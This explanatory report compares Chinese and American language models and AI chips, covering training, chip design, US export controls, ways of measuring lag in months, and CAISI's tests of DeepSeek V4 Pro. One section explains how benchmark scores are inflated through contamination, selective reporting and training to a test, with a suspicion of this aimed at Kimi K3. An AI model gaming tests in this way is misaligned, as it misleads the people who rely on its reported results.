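# How far Chinese AI models and chips trail Western ones, and how much it matters for competitiveness

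## The models, chips and companies being compared

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but China trails in both language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the chips that run them. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, estimated in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its model of that name trailed the best American models in reasoning by about three to six months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the strongest chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is about four years behind those of the American company Nvidia. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Both estimates measure distance from the frontier, meaning the most capable models or chips publicly available at a given date. How much either delay matters depends on whether the aim is to sell a service, advance the technology or do without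 American supplies.

### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted little by little during training. The largest models have trillions of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", divides much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through a few of them. It saves a lot of calculation but not as much memory, because the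 computer must keep all the experts ready.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software corrects the parameters after each batch of predictions. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. A pre-trained model has a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so post-training trains it to answer questions, write code and use other software. DeepSeek's engineers did this in an unusual order, first making separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields. Each specialist learned from worked examples and was then trained further through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The engineers then trained a single model to reproduce what all the specialists could do. This is a form of distillation,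 which means training one model on the outputs of another. The term has become political because American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

More post-training can produce a noticeably better model without a new round of pre-training. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said on its Kimi site that the model was its earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power used for post-training. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. A new version number therefore doesn't always mean a model trained from scratch, and the two can differ greatly in cost.

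After training a model, the developer decides whether to publish its weights. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, although the developer may keep the training data private. Users can reach a closed model only through services that the developer controls or licenses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while most of the well-known Chinese models are open. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of one of them, Kimi K3, as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. In its launch post (Kimi, 2026), however, Moonshot recommends running the model on a linked group of 64 or more AI chips, so most people who use it will do so through a company that hosts it.

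Not all Chinese models are open, though. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported at the launch that this was a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised only smaller versions of the series for download, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

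Running a finished model to answer users is called inference, and it also has two stages, which put different demands on a chip. During prefill the model reads the prompt. All the tokens are there from the start, so the chip can process many at once, and the limit is how fast it can calculate. During decode the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory again, along with stored intermediate results from the text so far (the "KV cache"). It does little arithmetic with each byte it fetches, so memory speed is usually the limit. Price lists also separate reading from writing. Alibaba, for example, charges $1.50 per million tokens that Qwen4-Max reads and $4.50 per million that it writes.

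### What is inside an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that language models need, which applies the same simple operations to huge tables of numbers. The finished chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside it and supplies it with data. Both rest on an interposer, a base with dense copper wiring that connects them through thousands of short paths. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

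How much a logic die of a given size can do depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Each new node packs transistors, the tiny switches that carry out computations, more tightly. Nodes have names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm". A smaller number means a denser node, but it no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip. Nvidia's newest design, Rubin, uses a 3 nm node. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses a 7 nm node, with about half as many transistors per square millimetre.

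Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two variants, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Both use the same logic dies, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second to and from its memory, while the 950DT moves 4 terabytes. According to Epoch AI, they differ because Huawei cannot get enough HBM. Huawei probably gives the 950PR a slower but more plentiful kind of memory, because slower memory hurts prefill less than decode, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

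Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data from the others, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia connects 72 of its processors in one rack as a single fast system, while Huawei connects 384 weaker ones across 16 racks. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of software tools refined over nearly two decades. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that developers often complain of CANN's crashes and thin documentation. Poor links and poor software both lower a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical computing power that does useful work, and specification sheets do not show this loss.

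### The companies

| | China | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, ByteDance (Doubao) | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) |
| Design of AI chips | Huawei (Ascend), Cambricon | Nvidia, AMD, Google (TPU) |
| Manufacture of logic dies | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) |
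| Advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | None yet | ASML (Netherlands) |

Among the Chinese model developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are young companies whose main business is AI. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can fund their models from other businesses. Among the chip companies, Huawei is a large telecommunications company and Cambricon is a chip specialist. Neither owns a factory comparable to TSMC's, so both depend on foundries, which manufacture chips that other firms design. SMIC is China's most advanced foundry.

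"Western" is a convenient but inaccurate label, because the chips it covers are mostly designed by American companies and manufactured by Taiwanese and Korean ones. Nvidia, AMD and Google do the design, TSMC makes the logic dies, and Korean companies supply much of the memory. Google originally developed its accelerators, called TPUs, for its own data centres.

Chinese chips and models also rely partly on foreign technology. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts, partly through smuggling, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use up the last of them in 2026. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent, another Chinese internet group, planned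 to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference. More recently, Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek V4 launched in April 2026 with a promise of "full support" from Huawei's chips, but support for running a model isn't evidence of which chips its developer trained it on. For the most part, then, a strong Chinese model is evidence of Chinese developers' ability but provides little evidence about Chinese chips.

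### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen4-Max

Most people outside the field first heard of Chinese language models in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). R1 cost less than comparable American models. Stock markets around the world fell on the news. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.2 in December.

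Releases came faster in 2026. DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 on 24 April, under a standard licence with very few conditions. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) thought the Pro version was the largest open-weight model yet released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published the weights on the 27th, making it the new largest open-weight model. Moonshot conceded that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max the same month, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to the chronology in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

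When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November.

### US export controls

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, and over time of high-bandwidth memory and a widening range of chipmaking tools. The limits on tools have probably had the most lasting effect. Epoch AI expects that SMIC, without advanced lithography machines, will get no further than a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. American and Taiwanese rules also stop TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. US policy on finished chips has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed slower products, such as the H20, to stay under the limits. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence even for those, but it relented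 in July. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second-best chip, in return for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines that deal. Two months later Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, an American enforcement official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that senior members of Congress complained of gaps in the controls on tools. The newest rule, detailed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it adds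 licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on to China.

### Three senses of competitiveness

People who argue about whether China is "competitive" in AI often mean different things by the word. Commercial competitiveness means winning users and revenue. After the launch of Kimi K3, technology specialist Alvin Graylin argued in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that 98% of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a model that was 1 or 2% better. If he is right about customers and prices, a model can trail the frontier and still sell very well.

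Technological competitiveness means keeping up with the frontier, so even a good model loses ground if it doesn't improve. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

Strategic competitiveness is a country's ability to meet its own needs without supplies from a rival. The Chinese government has been encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", even though Washington now permits sales of the H200 and AMD's MI308, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Avoiding the H200 makes it harder for a developer to train the best possible model next year, but a government worried that Washington will reverse its policy again can still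 be better off with a slower chip from Huawei.

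## What it means for a model to be months behind

There are two ways to measure how far one model trails another. The score gap is the difference between their results on the same test or index at one date. The time lag is how long ago the leading side first reached the trailing side's current level. On 3 December 2026, the strongest public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on the Progress Index, a scale from Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, so the score gap was 31 points. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level on 1 September, so the time lag was 93 days, or about three months.

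The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) made this count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that the lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. Although Kimi K3.1 Pro got no worse over the next 29 days, the lag grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. On 23 October, when Moonshot launched the model without publishing its weights, the lag had been 52 days. Someone who quotes a lag without its date can therefore be wrong by a month or more, even with perfect test scores.

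### Which models the comparison covers

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, regardless of country. Tom's Hardware presented this finding as a lag between China and the United States in its headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. People often confuse the two comparisons, though this usually changes the number little. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so the two lags have been similar.

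The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag can differ, though. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Two days later, Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far back as Kimi. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is Chinese but closed, so a count of open-weight models leaves it out. If more Chinese developers keep their flagship models closed, the open-weight lag will grow even if Chinese models are as good as ever.

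A third comparison, between public models and those that developers keep to themselves, is much harder to make. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that it was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. If so, the company had a model of that standard about three and a half months before the public did, though scaling01 warns that staff may have started with an earlier version. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot date either side's. All the lags in this section are between public models. That is the right comparison for commercial competition, since customers can't buy unreleased models, but it may understate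 the American lead in technology.

### Why percentages mislead

Fortune (2026) reported that the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, showed China had nearly closed the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the figure most people quote, which is that the best American model was ahead by only 2.7% in March. The comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

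That division has no meaning, because an Arena rating has no natural zero. The ratings come from a formula first used for chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings counts. The expected share of votes for the leader, leaving out ties, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

so voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, this share would stay exactly the same, but the gap would "narrow" to 1.6%. If it took 1,000 points away, the gap would "widen" to 8.4%. As it happens, 56 to 44 is a modest lead, so readers of the 2.7% figure will not have gone far wrong about what voters prefer. They have still learned nothing about how long the Chinese developer would need to catch up, or about tasks too hard for a casual voter to judge.

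Bloomberg Intelligence publishes its own percentages for the gap between Chinese and US models. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months. By October it was 3%. The percentages seem to be based on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks scored out of 100. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of Anthropic's score, which rounds to the published 3%.

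Unlike Arena, LiveBench has a real zero, so its scores can be compared as percentages. But it is equally valid to compare the points each model lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's 16.6, which makes the Chinese model 14% worse by that measure. The maximum score of 100 causes a second problem. Suppose one developer always follows another by exactly six months and both are approaching 100. The percentage gap between their scores will shrink towards zero even though the follower remains six months behind. A fall from 15% to 3% within a year is probably too large for this effect to explain fully, and V4.1 Flash was a strong release, sixth in LiveBench's world ranking. Still, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst, Robert Lea, cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

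### Lags on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Turning scores into months requires a scale that stays comparable for years, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines dozens of benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A statistical fit then finds the capability that best accounts for each model's known results, so a model can get an ECI score without taking every test. scaling01 prefers this method to indexes whose makers choose the weight of each benchmark by hand.

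Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentage differences between scores are as meaningless here as on Arena. For example, the whole advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would come to 29%.

Epoch AI measures the lag on each day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model is that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

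Epoch AI has not updated that average, but it has published newer scores. Applying the same rule to the scores downloaded on 1 September 2026 gives the following lags.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model (ECI) | Best American model (ECI) | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 8.9 points | 7.1 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 points | 4.4 months |
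| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 points | 5.9 months |

Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July cut the lag by almost three months. By September the lag had grown back by more than half that amount, although the gap in scores hadn't changed. Measuring just after a big Chinese release makes the lag look shorter than it usually is, and that is when journalists and investors want a measurement.

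The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. K3's lag on launch day would have been under three months at the top of that range and a little over five at the bottom. The scores are therefore too imprecise to settle whether China is four or five months behind.

### One model, several lags

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of index matters, because several people measured its lag at about the same time. On Artificial Analysis's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, it came between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, from which scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half. On the same firm's Progress Index, Raschka found a lag of 95 days when the weights came out on 27 July, equivalent to 84 days at launch. On the ECI, the lag at launch was 4.4 months.

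Much of the difference comes from the tests in each index. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight, and the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Moonshot's K3 was very good at both kinds of task. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. K3 was therefore much nearer the frontier in some kinds of work than in others, and the two indexes weight those kinds of work differently.

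DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, but that covered only reasoning. V4-Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI when it appeared in April 2026, just short of GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. The uncertainty in V4-Pro's score could bring the lag down to about five months, so DeepSeek may have been right, but its estimate is on the optimistic side. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, was also optimistic. He told China Daily that China was two to three months behind, "roughly the equivalent of a single model generation", but gave no method. A US government estimate, which rests partly on tests the developers had not seen, is higher, at eight months.

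### Why eight points made four months and not seven

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 ECI points on average, and by four months. It also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points should take about seven months (8/14 of a year), which doesn't seem to fit with the four-month lag.

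Most of the missing time comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Each ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the whole index many times, each time from a different random resampling of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model comes out ahead of an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. An open-weight model can therefore count as level even if its score is lower, whereas the score gap is one central estimate minus the other. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

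The remaining discrepancy of about one month is more likely to come from the frontier moving in jumps than from unusually fast progress in early 2026. Dividing by 14 assumes steady progress, but the real lag depends on the date of the first release to pass the trailing model. With so few releases in five months, a one-month discrepancy is not surprising. On the scores from September, the frontier rose 6.6 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, a pace of 18 points a year, which would reduce the expected lag to between five and six months. But Epoch refits the index as new results come in, and on the scores behind the four-month figure, the same rise was only 5.2 points, almost exactly the usual pace.

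The stricter figure, six months, is better to compare with most other lags, including Raschka's, because those also require a matching score. Epoch gives two reasons why even this figure could be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and developers of closed models do not always release their best models.

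### How long until China matches today's frontier

A backward-looking lag is the time the leader took to cover the current gap in scores. Many people who ask about the gap want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to match today's frontier. Estimating it requires a forecast of how fast the follower will cover the same distance.

scaling01 tried this in July 2026, with Mythos Preview as the target and an estimated ECI score of 161 for it. The overall Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone, both steeper, pointed to late December 2026, which is a little under nine months. Both forecasts were roughly twice K3's backward-looking lag of four to five months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of target, because the backward-looking figure took no account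 of Mythos at all.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considered about equal to Mythos, on the Progress Index. Moonshot launched it four and a half months after Fable 5 came out and six and a half months after Mythos was announced, sooner than even the faster forecast. This suggests that the forecast was too pessimistic but doesn't quite disprove it, because the forecast was for the ECI, where K3 had a longer lag than on the Progress Index.

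Such forecasts also assume that American developers will continue as before. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what would happen if those developers deliberately slowed down. Some Chinese capability comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and some comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation of American models. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so they would not necessarily close a three-month lag in three months. A constant lag in months also does not always mean a constant difference in ability, since progress may compound.

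### Whether the lag is shrinking

Most of the narrowing had happened by mid-2025. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. About a year and a half later, Raschka put it at three months, using another index from the same firm. His lags at release also show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found that the average lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

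A single index can easily lead to a different conclusion. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been falling since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this prediction and repeated the analysis on 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across all of them was almost flat, at just under five months. Most of the apparent catching-up was in programming, where the lag on the coding index had dropped from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other indexes, the lag had grown moderately. On 3 December, the lag on the Progress Index was the 93 days that Raschka counted.

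Dborin's flat average also gives a lag on an old, easy test the same weight as a lag on a hard new one. Some of the 18 benchmarks, such as MATH-500, are old tests on which strong models can hardly improve. If a closed model scored 97% on such a test two years ago and the best open-weight model scores 96% today, the lag is two years, but the difference has no practical importance. The growth in the lag on "most other" benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how far open-weight models have fallen behind. The coding result deserves more than one-eighteenth of the weight, because progress in coding is quick and commercially important.

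There is also some evidence that the gap is really narrowing on longer tasks. Mozilla used data from the research group METR, which rates models by how long a task, measured in human working time, they can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones could, but the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Straight-line forecasts do not have a good record here, as Dborin's example shows, and Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

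In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these resets. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. Its makers design it to separate the models of the day, and people stop caring about it once nearly every developer does well. A single trend line through several years therefore mixes tests that measured different things. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and compare open-weight and closed models within each one, on benchmarks from that era. A closed developer opens each era with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and the gap closes until the next breakthrough. They find that in each era open-weight models have taken half as long as in the one before to match the closed model that started it.

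This fits the sawtooth in Epoch's scores and the lack of a steady trend in Raschka's. It's weak evidence for a law, though, because three eras give only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by what they call "personal taste". They also measure the time needed to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the closed developers have usually released several better ones. Faster imitation shortens the lag behind the current frontier only if the leaders don't speed up as well, and they did. The frontier has gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the earlier models without reasoning.

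## Results on tests the developers did not choose

In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old at the time. US government testers ran different tests on the same model and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A developer's honest scores can therefore imply a much shorter lag than outside testers would find. The size of this difference depends on the subject. In contest mathematics, Chinese models do about as well as American ones no matter who runs the test, but in the summer of 2026 they were far behind in hacking.

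### Why developers' own results look better

Part of the reason is that each developer chooses which of the hundreds of existing benchmarks to report. Suppose a model trails its rival by an average of five points across 40 tests, and the gap has a standard deviation of five points. If the developer reports only the 20 tests on which its model compares best, the average gap shrinks to about one point, even though every published score is true. American developers choose their benchmarks too, so readers should discount their launch tables in the same way.

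Contamination inflates scores. Questions from public tests circulate on the internet, often with answers, and developers may include them in training data by accident or on purpose. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Testers try to prevent this with held-out tests, whose questions are not public. Even those questions rarely stay completely secret, because testing a closed model usually requires sending them to its developer's servers.

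A developer can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by producing thousands of practice tasks in the same style and applying reinforcement learning until the model does them well. The score goes up, but the model may improve much less at other work. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected this of Kimi K3, whose brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'". Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and was giving an impression rather than a measurement. K3 did look very strong in the results published by Moonshot's Kimi team, scoring 42.0 on the coding benchmark SWE-Marathon, against 35.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 39.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat both on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

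Distillation can make a model uneven in a similar way, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers learns mostly about the subjects those answers cover.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, the model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of abstract puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which a limited number of outside companies may have seen.

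The other seven are more familiar kinds of test. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 security exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain difficult science questions, and the three mathematics tests come from high-school contests. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's combined rating in the last row.

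| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
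| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Combined rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and within seven on the science questions and software repairs. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the remaining three benchmarks, which include both held-out tests.

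For software engineering, CAISI used both a public test and a held-out one, PortBench, so the results can be compared directly. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later showed the same pattern. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

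PortBench and CTF-Archive seem to be better at separating the strongest models from the merely good ones, whatever country they come from. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell from 73% on SWE-Bench to 41% on PortBench, almost exactly as far as V4 Pro. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, even though its questions are public. Some of the Chinese models' drop may come from their developers having trained on public questions, but the nine scores can be explained without it.

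### How CAISI turned the scores into eight months

CAISI used item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but in a simpler form without slopes. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

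Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) are $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$, so the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task and depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI expresses ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as in Arena's ratings. In the DeepSeek evaluation, it described the scale as three times the odds for every 200 points, which is nearly the same.

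GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,260 and V4 Pro has 800, which means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times lower. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds would be about 0.64 to 1, so it would solve the task about 39% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would still succeed about 88% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the first task and 11 on the second, which is one reason easy benchmarks make models look alike.

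These predictions are for a typical task, because the method gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both solved 96% of the PUMaC problems. If the problems were all equally hard, the formula would predict about 63% for V4 Pro, given GPT-5.5's score. Even on CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro did worst, its overall odds of success were only about a fifth of GPT-5.5's. The gap is smaller than predicted partly because a benchmark mixes tasks both models solve with tasks neither can solve, which pulls their averages together.

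CAISI estimated the time lag by finding the American model with a rating similar to V4 Pro's, which was GPT-5. V4 Pro's rating has a moderate uncertainty of 28 points either way. CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's best models over time, and the American line was also roughly eight months ahead.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

There are good reasons to doubt the eight-month figure. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's questions or check whether its scoring is fair, and CAISI had not published a full description of the test when it released the result. CAISI also gives each of its five domains equal weight, although V4 Pro took only one test in cyber and one in abstract reasoning. Those tests produced two of its three worst results, and they weigh heavily in the estimate. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the department that runs the chip export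 controls, and a large American lead makes those controls look successful.

CAISI replies that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This rules out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the set could still lean towards known weaknesses. CAISI already had some idea where a Chinese model was likely to struggle, because in December 2025 it had published scores showing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about level with GPT-5 on general knowledge but well behind it in cybersecurity.

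CAISI seems to have run the tests fairly. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, then reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check its setup. All the models used the same simple agent software and had the same token budgets. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

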